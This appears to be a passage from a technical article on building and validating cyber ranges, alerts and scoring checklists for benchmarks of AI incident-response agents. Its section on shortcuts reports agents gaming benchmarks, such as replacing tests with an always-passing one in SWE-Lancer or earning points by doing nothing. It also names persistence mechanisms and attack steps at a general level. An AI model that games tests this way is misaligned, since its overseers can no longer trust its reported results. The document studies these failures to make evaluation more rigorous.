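| Can the evidence support the expected conclusion? | Ask an investigator who has not seen the blueprint to reach it from the same files | A lucky guess earns points, and an honest "unknown" loses them |
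| Does the reference repair work? | Apply it to a copy, reboot, attack again and test the business service | A plan that leaves the intruder inside, or breaks the shop, gets full marks |

### Evidence that a step succeeded

The script's log shows that it sent a command, but not what the command did. CVE-Bench, for example, tests how well agents break into web applications. In one type of attack, the intruder makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. CVE-Bench counted this attack as a success if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this overstated the agents' success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

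A more reliable check looks for something that only a successful attack could produce. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent's attack on a database can retrieve a random string from it. To show control of a host in one of their networks, the agent must leave a marker file there, in root's own folder if the task requires root access. For web applications, they also check which address the agent attacked, so that the agent gets no credit for exploiting a different flaw of the same type.

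In a response range, such markers would end up on the disk the agent investigates. This may have happened in SecRespond. The file listings for Log4j-RCE and Next.js-RCE include `.privesc_proof`, and the listing for ASP.NET-ViewState includes `wmi-fired.log` and `mssql-trigger-fired.log`. Wang and colleagues don't explain these files, but the names suggest that someone was recording which attack steps had worked.

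A builder can avoid this by using markers only in a rehearsal. The builder then restores the clean snapshot, runs the attack again without markers, and compares the traces with those from the rehearsal. Records on the attacker's machine, such as the output of each command, can confirm that the final run worked without adding anything to the victim host.

### How RangeFactory builds and tests a range

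ScenarioForge checks that the conditions for an attack are in place, but doesn't exploit the vulnerable services. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out the whole attack before it accepts a range. Its ranges test attacking agents, not responders. Language-model agents build the ranges in three steps.

1. **Atomization** turns one vulnerable application into a tested building block, called an atom. An agent attacks the application on its own and records a procedure that works. A second agent then tests what an intruder could do from there, such as run commands, read files or reach another network. RangeFactory uses only the abilities that these tests confirm.
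2. **Orchestration** combines atoms into a network with three layers and one vulnerable machine in each. The intruder must take over the first machine to reach the second, and the second to reach the third. RangeFactory rejects a combination if the intruder would not gain what the next attack requires.
3. **Validation** starts the network, checks that its machines and services respond, and has an agent attempt the complete attack with the saved procedures. The agent has one hour and at most 300 turns.

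Each vulnerable machine has a hidden objective, so the attacking agent can't pass just by claiming success. If the weakness lets an intruder retrieve data, the objective is a planted marker. Otherwise, a separate verifier looks for another effect that the weakness should allow. The agent can't see the expected value or the test. The verifier also checks who achieved the objective, on which machine and in what order, so an agent can't pass by reaching the last machine through an unintended opening.

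| Step | Started with | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Atomization | 257 candidate environments | 239 atoms (93.0%) |
| Orchestration | 23,789 proposed combinations | 1,840 ranges (7.7%) |
| Validation | 1,840 ranges | 1,148 ranges (62.4%) |

The 18 environments that failed atomization lacked files or behaved unreliably. The first validation pass took an average of 16.2 minutes per range, or 26 minutes for each range that Jiang and colleagues kept.

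Jiang and colleagues made the 1,840 ranges by placing each of 460 attack chains in networks of four sizes. The 1,148 accepted ranges consist of 287 chains, each accepted at all four sizes. The yield is 62.4% whether counted by range or by chain, but the ranges were not independent trials, so it rests on 460 attacks rather than 1,840.

### Why parts that work alone fail together

One attack may not give the intruder the access that the next one needs. For example, an attack that only lets the intruder read files can't lead to one that has to start from a command line. RangeFactory can detect this mismatch before it builds anything.

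Other conflicts appear only when the network is running. An attack may need the victim to connect back to the intruder, and that connection may have worked when the application ran alone but fail when a firewall between them blocks it. An attack may also need a program that was on the original attacking machine but is missing from the machine the intruder has taken over.

Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of combining atoms, with 200 proposals for each.

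| Method | Passed the environment checks | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| Matching vulnerability and service descriptions | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| Matching what each attack needs and provides | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus known technical requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Even the random networks usually started correctly, but almost none supported the full attack. With the best method, 190 of the 200 ranges passed the environment checks, but only 89 attacks worked the first time. Another 31 worked after the agent received a diagnosis and tried again. A builder who relied on the environment checks alone would have accepted 70 ranges in which no attack had succeeded.

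But an attack can fail on a sound range. The first attack failed on 101 ranges that had passed the environment checks, and the diagnosis attributed 77 of these failures to the attacking agent and 24 to conflicts between the parts. In a separate test, another model, Kimi-K3, retried 150 rejected ranges and completed the attack on 12. RangeFactory keeps only the ranges that its own attacking agent can complete, so it discards some sound ones, and probably more of the hard ones.

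### What carries over to a response range

The 62.4% yield is a poor predictor of the yield for a benchmark like SecRespond. RangeFactory links published vulnerabilities across three containers, while each SecRespond range has one victim host, and in half of the SecRespond ranges the intruder gets in through a weak setting or password. SecRespond's attacks are also scripted, which avoids the mistakes an agent would make but means the attack can't adapt when something unexpected happens.

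Builders still need to test the whole attack on the finished host, because steps can interfere with each other even on a single machine. In Shiro-Fastjson, for example, the intruder tries to uninstall the security product. A builder who tested that step alone might count its success as a pass, but in the full attack it could prevent the alerts that later steps should trigger.

RangeFactory also usefully sorts failures by what needs fixing. If the attack fails because a server didn't start, the builder can repair the server and rerun the same script. If two steps conflict, the blueprint has to change. Jiang and colleagues record these conflicts for use in later ranges. Without the record, 21 of 24 known conflicts recurred in the next batch, compared with eight when RangeFactory used it.

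RangeFactory's users are attackers, so it doesn't need to check whether an attack leaves evidence or whether the host can be repaired. It could accept a network that keeps no logs, which would leave a responder with very little to investigate.

### Whether the traces survived

Once the attack has worked, the builder should look for every expected trace in the copy that the agent will receive, because traces on the running host may be lost before they reach that copy. Some Linux systems empty certain temporary folders at startup, so a restart before the snapshot could delete a miner stored there, like the one in SSH-Miner. Packing and unpacking the disk can also destroy evidence, such as the file times in Redis-RCE.

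The builder can automate much of this check with a script that opens each file on the list and looks for the expected line, setting or program. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend that agent benchmarks in general include an automatic "oracle solver", which shows that the setup is correct by completing the task. For an investigation, such a script proves only that the evidence exists. Whoever writes it already knows where to look and what the evidence means, so someone without that knowledge should also work through the case.

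### Impossible tasks and shortcuts

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist distinguishes two conditions for a trustworthy result. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve the task exactly when it has the skill under test. It has outcome validity if the scoring reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

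In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer work, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had become impossible because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success by 28 percentage points. A frozen disk avoids this problem, but a checkpoint can still be impossible from the start if its evidence is missing.

Trial runs can help find such checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to look closely when agents consistently fail tasks that should be easy. In SecRespond, the best of 23 models averaged 0.67 out of 3 for detecting the Hydra residue in SSH-Miner, so the results give little reassurance that the evidence is sufficient. In Redis-RCE, 21 models scored zero for noticing that the `deploy` account could run commands as root without a password. But Qwen3.7 Max and Qwen3.7 Plus got full marks, so that checkpoint is hard but solvable.

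Other tasks had shortcuts. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passed and score 100% without doing any of the work. In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. The correct response was to leave the booking alone, so an agent that did nothing passed all of them.

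SecRespond has a similar weakness. In SSH-Miner, Redis-RCE and Docker-Escape, the agent receives an empty vulnerability list, and the correct conclusion is that the intruder didn't use a published software flaw. An agent could reach that conclusion by copying the empty list, without opening the disk. Copying the list would give the wrong answer in Shiro-Fastjson and Next.js-RCE, where the list is also empty but the disk contains vulnerable software.

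A builder can test for shortcuts by giving an agent the alerts and scan results but no disk. The agent's score shows how many points require no investigation of the disk. An empty set of reports should score zero. Ordinary trial runs can also expose shortcuts. A pilot study revealed some in the benchmark of scientific research agents in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), and the benchmark's developers then changed the test procedure to close them.

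The final answer alone may not reveal that an agent took a shortcut. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the recorded actions in 1,435 attempts at 240 hacking challenges, where the agent has to find a hidden string. Depending on the benchmark, only 62–87% of the strings that agents recovered followed an attack visible in the record. Some of the rest were still legitimate. Human reviewers checked 127 strings that first appeared in an agent's reasoning and judged that the agent had worked out 115 of them.

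Milner and colleagues also tried to identify unsupported answers by searching for keywords in the command that produced the string. This hardly worked, because the same command could be part of an honest analysis in one attempt and turn up the answer by luck in another. A range builder who wants to know how agents earned their points should therefore read some complete investigations, including successful ones.

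### How to test a repair

In remediation validation, the builder tests their own repair of the compromised host, which gives graders a sound standard for judging the agents' plans. The test requires a bootable copy of the host on an isolated network with a separate attacker machine.

Checking that every service is running is not enough to confirm a repair after a break-in. The shop may have kept working throughout, so a repair that changed nothing could pass. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab, a benchmark of cloud failures, counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards. That check makes some sense after an outage.

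*Incident-Arena* has 20 tasks in which agents diagnose or repair live systems. A program checks each repair while traffic continues or after the affected service restarts. The restart matters in a breach because many persistence mechanisms act only when the machine boots. Until then, a stopped miner looks the same as one that has been removed.

*InfraBench* (2026) shows why one overall test is not enough. One task is based on a fault at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity no longer matched the central registry. The benchmark applies 15 checks to the repair. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped, although the registry still held the old record. Others corrected the record but made another server unreachable. The strongest attempts usually restored the service and passed 14 checks but left the incident marked as open, and only one attempt closed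 it completely.

The checks should also accept more than one good repair. Zhu and colleagues recommend covering every outcome that counts as success, and checking parts of the system that the agent had no reason to change. A builder can check those parts by comparing the repaired host with the clean snapshot. Any remaining differences should come from ordinary activity or a deliberate part of the repair. Restoring the snapshot would not be a repair, because it would bring back the original weakness and erase any orders placed since it was taken.

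### Repairing Docker-Escape

Docker-Escape makes a good test because the host runs a legitimate business application in one container and the intruder's back door in another. The intruder got in through Docker's open management interface, and the back-door container is one of five persistence mechanisms. Wang and colleagues don't publish a reference repair, but a builder could validate one as follows:

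1. **Test the copy before repairing it.** The original entry should work, all five persistence mechanisms should be present, and the business application should complete a transaction. If the entry already fails, perhaps because of a network fault, its failure after the repair will prove nothing.
2. **Apply the repair.** Save the evidence, stop the miner, remove the five persistence mechanisms and close the management interface. Change any passwords the intruder could have read, including the database password stored in a container's settings. The application needs the new password too, or it will lose its database.
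3. **Reboot.** Docker can restart containers automatically. Depending on its settings, a back door that the builder stopped but didn't delete may return, and the business container may not.
4. **Retry the entry.** From the attacker machine, try the management interface and the intruder's SSH key. Both attempts should fail.
5. **Look for surviving persistence.** Wait until the scheduled task would have run, then open a root shell, because the line in the login file has no effect until someone does. List the containers and services as well.
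6. **Test the business application.** Repeat the transaction from the first step and confirm that the older data is still there.

The next table shows the expected results of four repairs, assuming Docker restarts both containers after a reboot. The second repair deals only with the range's three alerts, which cover the miner, the scheduled task and the system service. The third closes the interface and removes the persistence mechanisms, but also deletes every container as a precaution.

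| Check after the reboot | No repair | Alerts only | Every container deleted | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management interface | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Intruder's SSH key | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Scheduled task and service | Present | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Back-door container | Running | Running | Gone | Gone |
| Business application | Works | Works | Broken | Works |

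A test of the business application alone would pass the first two repairs, which don't keep the intruder out, and fail the third, which does. A test of security alone would pass the third repair even though it breaks the application. Wang and colleagues found the same gap in the agents' plans, which almost never included a check that the business container had survived.

A test that only retries the original entry can miss other routes to full control. A developer's account on this host belongs to the group that can run Docker, which amounts to root access. An intruder who had that developer's password could take over the machine again even with the management interface closed. The builder should also test that account, and either remove it from the group or record why the business needs the access.

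Some repairs have to be made outside the host. In NPM-Worm, the intruder uses a leaked key to a cloud account. Deleting the key from the disk does not stop it from working, so someone has to cancel it with the cloud provider. To test that part of the repair, the builder would need a disposable or simulated cloud account where they could confirm that the old key no longer works.

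## Choosing which alerts and scan results the agent sees

Besides the disk, a SecRespond agent receives up to three files of security-product data: one for alerts about suspicious processes, network connections and logins, one for vulnerability findings, and one for baseline results. Their contents determine how much of the intrusion the agent has to find for itself.

The table follows the descriptions of the ranges by Wang and colleagues. A beacon is a program that regularly contacts the intruder's server.

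| Range | Alerts | What the alerts cover | Vulnerability findings | Baseline findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiro-Fastjson | 15 | Entry, encoded commands, tampering with the security product, root access, persistence | None | Yes |
| RDP-Service-Abuse | 7 | Encoded commands, password theft, altered service | None | None |
| Log4j-RCE | 6 | Entry, webshell, root access, miner, scheduled task, log tampering | Yes | Yes |
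| Next.js-RCE | 6 | Miner and its connection, unusual process, webshell, scheduled task, service | None | Yes |
| SSH-Miner | 5 | Guessed password, miner and its connection, scheduled task, autorun change | None | Yes |
| Jenkins-RCE | 5 | Entry, miner and its connection, new account, scheduled task | None | None |
| Docker-Escape | 3 | Miner, scheduled task, service | None | None |
| ASP.NET-ViewState | 3 | Webshell, beacon, WMI trigger | Yes | Yes |
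| Redis-RCE | 2 | Reverse shell and its connection | None | None |
| NPM-Worm | 2 | Worm download, unusual process | None | Yes |

Eight of the ten ranges have no vulnerability findings. An empty list can be correct, as in SSH-Miner, or result from a gap in the scanner, as in Shiro-Fastjson. For Jenkins-RCE, Wang and colleagues mention no explicit vulnerability or baseline checks. An agent should treat an empty list as a limited scan result and a missing file as no result.

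A different scanner would have made some ranges easier. Wang and colleagues also ran a commercial scanner that examines a disk without installing anything on the host. It scored 50.0% on vulnerabilities and 43.6% on malicious files, processes and addresses, but 20.7% on unsafe settings and 2.1% on persistence. The two ranges where the agent's list includes vulnerability findings account for only 4 of the 16 vulnerability checkpoints, so this scanner probably found flaws on hosts where the list is empty.

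### The 30–40% rule

Wang and colleagues let only 30–40% of the intruder's actions trigger alerts in order to distinguish agents that only follow up the alerts from those that investigate the disk. They don't publish the number of actions in each attack, so outsiders can't confirm the ratio. A rough count from their descriptions gives very different shares:

| Range | Actions described | Actions with an alert | Share |
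|---|---|---|---|
| SSH-Miner | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Log4j-RCE | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Docker-Escape | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Redis-RCE | 8 | 1 | 13% |

This count treats a program and its network connection as one action, so two alerts can cover a single action. The shares also depend on how one divides the attack into actions. Counting the entry and the container escape in Docker-Escape as one action raises its share to 43%. But it's hard to find a sensible division that puts both SSH-Miner and Redis-RCE between 30% and 40%. The rule may describe an average across the ranges, or Wang and colleagues may have counted smaller steps.

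Each range was tested with only one set of alerts, so the results can't show whether another ratio would work better. This would be easy to test because the alerts are in a separate file. A builder could keep the disk the same and run each agent with no alerts, with the published alerts, and with an alert for every action. An agent that searches the disk thoroughly should score almost as well without alerts. The builder would first have to exclude any checkpoint whose only evidence is an alert, such as one for a connection that left no trace on the disk.

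### Two alerts in Redis-RCE

In Redis-RCE, the intruder uses the open database to add a login key to the root account, logs in, and opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim to the intruder's machine that gives the intruder a command line. The intruder then starts a miner disguised as the process Redis uses to save data in the background.

Both alerts concern the reverse shell. Neither covers the miner or the four ways back in: the added key, a scheduled job, a script that runs at every SSH login, and a boot script. The baseline checks return no findings, although the agent's baseline report should flag the open database and root login.

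An agent can still reach most of this evidence from the alerts. A reverse shell shows that someone could run commands on the host, so the agent should ask how they got in and whether they can return. The Redis settings show the missing password. Root's SSH folder holds both the added key and the login script, and the scheduled job and boot script are in places an investigator would normally check.

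Most models found the key and the boot script without an alert. The number of alerts is a poor guide to difficulty. Averaged over all 23 models, the detection score was 70.0% in Redis-RCE, which has two alerts, and 62.9% in Shiro-Fastjson, which has 15. NPM-Worm also has two alerts, but the 22 models that attempted it averaged 58.1%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Redis-RCE is among the easier ranges partly because alerts expose its persistence mechanisms, but their own description of the range says those mechanisms produce no alerts. A better explanation may be that the mechanisms are in standard locations.

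This also complicates comparing artifacts with and without alerts. If agents miss more of the artifacts without alerts, the cause may be the missing alerts or better hiding places. A builder could separate the two causes by making two versions of the alert file, one with an alert for the scheduled job and the other with an alert for the boot script. If agents find each artifact more often when it has an alert, the alert helped them find it.

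### Collected or synthetic?

Wang and colleagues appear to give conflicting accounts of where the alerts and scan results came from. In the paper, they say they collected the data through the security platform's API after the attack and saved it as static files. On the dataset card, they call it "synthetic", and the folder is named `sas-mock`.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Alibaba Cloud uses "sas" as the fixed source identifier in requests for alert lists from its security service. Its Security Center also combines real-time alerts, vulnerability scans and configuration checks, the same three kinds of data that the agent receives. Alibaba Cloud lists suspicious processes, webshells, unusual logins and suspicious network connections among the Security Center's alert types.

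The dataset card also calls the disks synthetic, although they come from hosts that Wang and colleagues set up and attacked. They use the word in the ethics statement when explaining that the data contain nothing from customers or production systems. "Synthetic" therefore probably means that the incident was staged, and "mock" probably means that saved files stand in for the live product.

The builders may still have edited the alerts. In SSH-Miner, Docker-Escape, Jenkins-RCE, Log4j-RCE and Next.js-RCE, alerts cover the miner and the scheduled task. Redis-RCE and NPM-Worm also have a miner and a scheduled task, but no alert covers either. The product may have missed them, its settings may have differed, or the builders may have removed alerts to reach the intended ratio.

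Anyone interpreting the results needs to know whether a gap in the output is the product's own blind spot, which a responder would also face, or something the builder created as part of the test design. Publishing the original output with a list of removed alerts would let readers tell which it is.

### One alert in 13,000

Wang and colleagues describe 54 alerts in SecRespond, all of which concern the attack, whereas very few alerts in a security operations centre would. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Prinos and Brush cite the study's findings that analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and that 0.01% were tied to true attacks.

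The centre averaged about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, after it began blocking some attackers automatically. The 0.01% figure applies only to the later period, when 1,114 of 14,429,534 alerts (0.0077%, or about one in 13,000) belonged to successful attacks.

Even this ratio depends heavily on one night, when an intruder got in through a database account with no password and used the server to scan and attack other machines. That break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. Without the break-in, the ratio would be about one in 1.1 million.

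Most of the other alerts were not strictly false. Yang and colleagues attribute 48.9% of them to benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched something with a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own security scan. They attribute another 27.4% to failed attacks and could not explain the remaining 23.7%, which may include unnoticed attacks.

At such a ratio, even a small error rate produces many false escalations. Of 25,000 alerts a day, two on average would belong to a successful attack. An agent that wrongly escalated 1% of the others would send analysts about 250 harmless alerts a day. In one of SIABENCH's tests, Jajodia and colleagues gave models 50 true alerts and 50 false ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all the true alerts and 46 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 96%. If it misjudged the same share of false alerts (8%) at the supercomputing centre, it would escalate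 about 2,000 of them a day. The test and the centre have different kinds of alerts, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a high score on a test with equal numbers of true and false alerts can hide a large number of false escalations.

A single-host range shouldn't copy this ratio, because someone has already picked out the host by the time a responder receives its disk. Matching the ratio would mean adding about 26,000 other alerts to Redis-RCE's two. Yang and colleagues' per-host figures are more useful here. The average host had 0.14 alerts in four hours, compared with 1,100 on the database server during the attack.

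At that average rate, a host would collect about 25 unrelated alerts in a month, so a month's alert file for Redis-RCE might contain 27 alerts instead of two. These figures are rough because a few busy hosts raise the average and the data cover only network alerts at one research centre. Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to alerts from hosts or EDR products.

Missing alerts were also common. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the study triggered no relevant network alert, and account owners, administrators or other tools discovered them. In the database break-in, the first alert came only after the intruder had got in and started scanning other machines. In SecRespond's SSH-Miner, Log4j-RCE and Jenkins-RCE, by contrast, an alert shows how the intruder got in.

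Host security products also have large detection gaps. Prinos and Brush cite work by Virkud and colleagues in which the detection rules of three products covered about 48–55% of ATT&CK techniques. Even a covered technique may not trigger an alert in a particular attack. SecRespond's 30–40% is therefore plausible, although it is a share of actions rather than techniques.

### Adding false, late and missing alerts

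In *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) treat all three faults as normal in their design of SOC-bench. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded activity through Wazuh, an open-source system that collects logs and raises alerts. They then selected 1,247 alerts, 225 from an attack and 1,022 from harmless activity, using a fixed random seed that makes the selection repeatable. The agent receives one alert at a time and searches the logs before closing or escalating it.

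Five common ways of organising an agent missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When their searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system that requires stronger evidence before it closes an alert and has a separate agent challenge each decision. That system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. SecRespond can't measure this kind of error, because none of its alerts should be closed.

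But the harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH are too easy to tell apart from the attack alerts. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than any agent in the study did. A builder should make sure that ordinary activity triggers some of the same rules as the attack.

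On the Redis-RCE host, for instance, a nightly backup could open an unusual outbound connection, and an administrator's maintenance job could trigger the rule for scheduled tasks. The disk must contain the backup script and the job, or the agent will have no evidence that these alerts are false alarms. The checklist must also reward the agent for ruling them out, or they will hardly affect the score.

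The builder can add most kinds of noise without making the test less repeatable:

| Noise | How to add it | Cost in repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts | Save what the product reports during ordinary use | None once saved, but a rebuilt host may produce a different set |
| Failed attacks | Run attempts that fail from other addresses | None once saved |
| Missing alerts | Remove them from the file | None |
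| Alerts with a late report time | Record both the event time and the later report time | None |
| Alerts that arrive during the investigation | Release them while the agent works | Agents may have different evidence when they make the same decision |

An isolated range has no outsiders trying to break in, so its designers have to add failed attacks themselves. Adding them to Redis-RCE would make it usefully harder, because the agent would have to work out which of several suspicious addresses belonged to the successful intruder.

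A late report time can mislead an agent that sorts alerts by when they arrived. If the product reported the reverse shell an hour after the shell opened, the agent might place it after the miner in the timeline. Every agent gets the same file, so late report times don't make the test less repeatable.

Releasing an alert during the investigation tests whether the agent revises a conclusion it has already reached. If the release depends on elapsed time, a slow connection to the model could change the result. Releasing the alert after a fixed number of agent actions avoids that, but one agent may have finished its report by then while another has barely started.

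The problem grows when the attacker also reacts to the agent. *OpenSec* describes a partial solution, a cache that stores the attacker's response to each combination of scenario, step, attacker state and agent action. Two agents that do the same thing in the same situation therefore get the same response, but once they act differently, the evidence they see can diverge. A live commercial EDR product can also behave differently between runs of the same attack, and such a cache can't control that variation.

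## Turning the traces into a scored checklist

Once the evidence is ready, the builder has to decide what a good investigation should find in it. For SecRespond, security experts wrote a checklist by hand for each range. The ten checklists contain 20 to 45 checkpoints each, 280 in all.

### From an altered login file to a checkpoint

The table shows how the line the intruder adds to root's login file in SSH-Miner becomes checkpoint 12. The first three rows follow Wang and colleagues, but the wording of the two criteria only illustrates what their scoring rules require.

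| Part | Checkpoint 12 |
|---|---|
| Artifact | An extra line in `/root/.bashrc` |
| Evidence source | That file in the disk snapshot |
| Skill | PER-I01, changes to shell start-up files |
| Detection criterion | The report identifies the line, cites the file and links the line to the intrusion |
| Planning criterion | The plan saves a copy of the file, removes only the intruder's line, and opens a new root shell to confirm that nothing malicious runs |

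Many checkpoints don't start from a trace. The 23 in SSH-Miner cover:

- seven traces of the attack, such as the miner, the scheduled task and the system service
- seven weaknesses, such as root login over SSH and a database password in a command history
- five results of the investigation, such as the entry point and a timeline
- four repair tasks, such as blocking the attacker's address and restarting services

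The builder has to take the weaknesses from the blueprint or a separate review of the host, because comparing the two snapshots won't reveal them.

Some of the investigation checkpoints are hard to satisfy. For example, nearly every model scored close to zero on the one that requires a comprehensive search for persistence mechanisms. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents don't search the whole host. But they tell the judges to give no credit for anything an agent may have checked but didn't report, so an agent that looked in ten places and reported only the three where it found something could lose these points too. A builder could tell an incomplete search from an incomplete report by reading the agent's recorded commands.

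### Five dimensions and 52 skills

The checkpoints differ from range to range, so Wang and colleagues link them to a common list of 52 capability items in five dimensions.

| Dimension | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion entities | 12 | Mining processes, webshells, the attacker's address |
| Persistence mechanisms | 21 | Scheduled tasks, altered login files, database backdoors |
| Baseline risks | 7 | SSH settings, exposed databases, weak credentials |
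| Vulnerability risks | 4 | Flaws in Java components and web frameworks |
| Investigation and response quality | 8 | Entry point, attack timeline, honesty, checks after the repair |

For instance, the item for shell start-up files uses one checkpoint from each of six ranges, including checkpoint 12 in SSH-Miner. A model's average over the six is better evidence of the skill than its result on a single host.

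One checkpoint can count towards several items, which sometimes makes an item hard to interpret. Five of the seven checkpoints for honesty and calibrated confidence also measure whether the agent found the entry point. In SSH-Miner, an agent that correctly names the guessed password therefore also gets credit for honesty, even though an alert already reports the successful guess. A question that the evidence can't settle, where the right answer is "unknown", would test honesty more clearly.

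### How the points add up

For each checkpoint, a judge can award up to three points for detection:

- discovery: the report identifies the problem
- evidence: it cites something specific, such as a file path, log line or setting
- attribution: it links the problem to the right cause or step of the attack

The judge can also award up to two points for planning:

- correctness: the proposed repair is technically right
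- completeness: the plan includes verification and deals with edge cases and side effects

Wang and colleagues then calculate the scores as follows:

- Checkpoint score = points awarded ÷ maximum points (3 for detection, 2 for planning)
- Range score = sum of the checkpoint scores ÷ number of scored checkpoints × 100%
- Capability score = the same average, taken over every checkpoint linked to that capability

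Detection and planning have separate scores, each averaged only over the checkpoints it applies to. An attack timeline, for example, doesn't count toward the planning average because it has nothing to repair.

The instructions for the judges include a sample record for SSH-Miner. Each of the 23 checkpoints has a detection score of up to 3 points, for a maximum of 69. Seventeen of them also have a planning score of up to 2 points, for a maximum of 34. The sample scores are 60 for detection (87.0%) and 28 for planning (82.4%).

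The sample is an output template that lists Claude Opus 4.7 as both the tested model and the judge, and it doesn't match the published results. The model's published checkpoint scores add up to 53.67 points for detection (77.8%) and 28.33 for planning (83.3%), with fractions because the scores are averaged across three judges. Since every judge reads this template before grading, a builder would do better to leave the model names and totals blank, in case they influence the scores.

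The division between detection and planning isn't always clear. In SSH-Miner, the four repair tasks also carry detection points, although it is unclear what it means to "discover" that someone should restart a service. They account for 12 of the 69 points. In Jenkins-RCE, similar follow-up tasks count only towards planning. An agent that doesn't verify its repairs loses detection points in SSH-Miner but not in Jenkins-RCE.

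A model's overall score is the average of its range scores. Shiro-Fastjson has 45 checkpoints and the Windows range, RDP-Service-Abuse, has 20, so each Windows checkpoint affects the overall score roughly twice as much. Wang and colleagues tell users on the dataset card not to combine detection and planning into one number, but their paper does so in Claude Opus 4.7's 72.4% average.

An agent loses points for three kinds of mistake. If it invents a vulnerability, file or log entry, the judge sets its detection score for that checkpoint to zero. If it names the wrong cause, it loses the attribution point. If its plan could destroy data or interrupt a service and includes no warning of the risk, its planning score for that checkpoint becomes zero.

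None of these rules directly penalises false accusations. An agent could list every scheduled job on the host as suspicious and still earn the point for finding the intruder's job. The rule against invention is also hard to enforce, because the judge receives the reports and the checklist but not the disk. If an agent reports a malicious file that isn't on the checklist, the judge can't check whether the file exists.

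### Checking the judges

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each grade every report. Each pair of judges gave identical scores on 72–75% of the checkpoints, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.86–0.87. GPT was the strictest judge. All three judges were also among the models being tested, but none clearly favoured models from its own developer.

Agreement shows that the judges apply the checklist in much the same way, but all three could make the same mistake. To check for this, a security expert graded 60 randomly chosen checkpoints from all ten ranges without seeing the judges' scores. The expert graded each checkpoint on ten agent runs.

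The expert's and the judges' scores differed by an average of 0.15 points, and by no more than one point in 98% of cases. Their weighted kappa was 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. This version of kappa counts a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, so they probably didn't inflate the results.

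This is strong evidence that the models can apply the checklist roughly as this expert does. However, one expert's grades can't show whether other specialists would agree. If two experienced responders often disagreed about whether a plan was complete, close agreement with one of them would show only that the models grade the way that person does. The expert also used the same checklist, so the comparison can't show whether the checklist rewards the right things. With about six checkpoints per range, the comparison also gives little information about any single range.

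Agreement on plans could also be lower than the combined figure, but Wang and colleagues don't report it separately. Judging whether a report names a file is easier than judging whether a plan adequately accounts for side effects. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* (2026) describes a similar difference in HelpBench, a test of chatbots' security advice. HelpBench also uses checklists written by experienced specialists, and its automated grader matched human experts closely on facts but less closely on tone.

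To resolve these doubts, a builder could have three or more experts grade the same plans independently, report how well the experts agree, and use that level of agreement as the standard for the judges.

### What the scores reveal about the ranges

The newest results on AI investigation come from a different benchmark, Cisco's open test for security agents, which Yang and Karbasi (2026) present in *Sec-ACE*. It has 37 investigation scenarios with 325 questions, according to Antipov (2026) in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on these, with 76.6%, but the best result on questions about Windows activity records was 64.3%.

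Those scores aren't comparable with SecRespond's, which come from a different task. Wang and colleagues tested 23 models, all older than Claude Opus 5.5, so their results are better evidence about the ranges than about the limits of current AI. The table shows the average and best score in each range.

| Range | Average detection | Best detection | Average planning | Best planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
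| Log4j-RCE | 85.4% | 96.5% | 56.0% | 81.5% |
| Docker-Escape | 74.3% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 86.0% |
| Redis-RCE | 70.0% | 87.5% | 53.1% | 76.5% |
| SSH-Miner | 69.2% | 77.8% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Next.js-RCE | 67.6% | 93.1% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| Jenkins-RCE | 64.8% | 78.9% | 46.8% | 70.2% |
| ASP.NET-ViewState | 64.5% | 85.9% | 27.9% | 49.3% |
| Shiro-Fastjson | 62.9% | 82.5% | 46.1% | 71.9% |
| NPM-Worm | 58.1% | 84.9% | 41.3% | 65.5% |
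| RDP-Service-Abuse | 57.5% | 89.5% | 46.9% | 66.7% |

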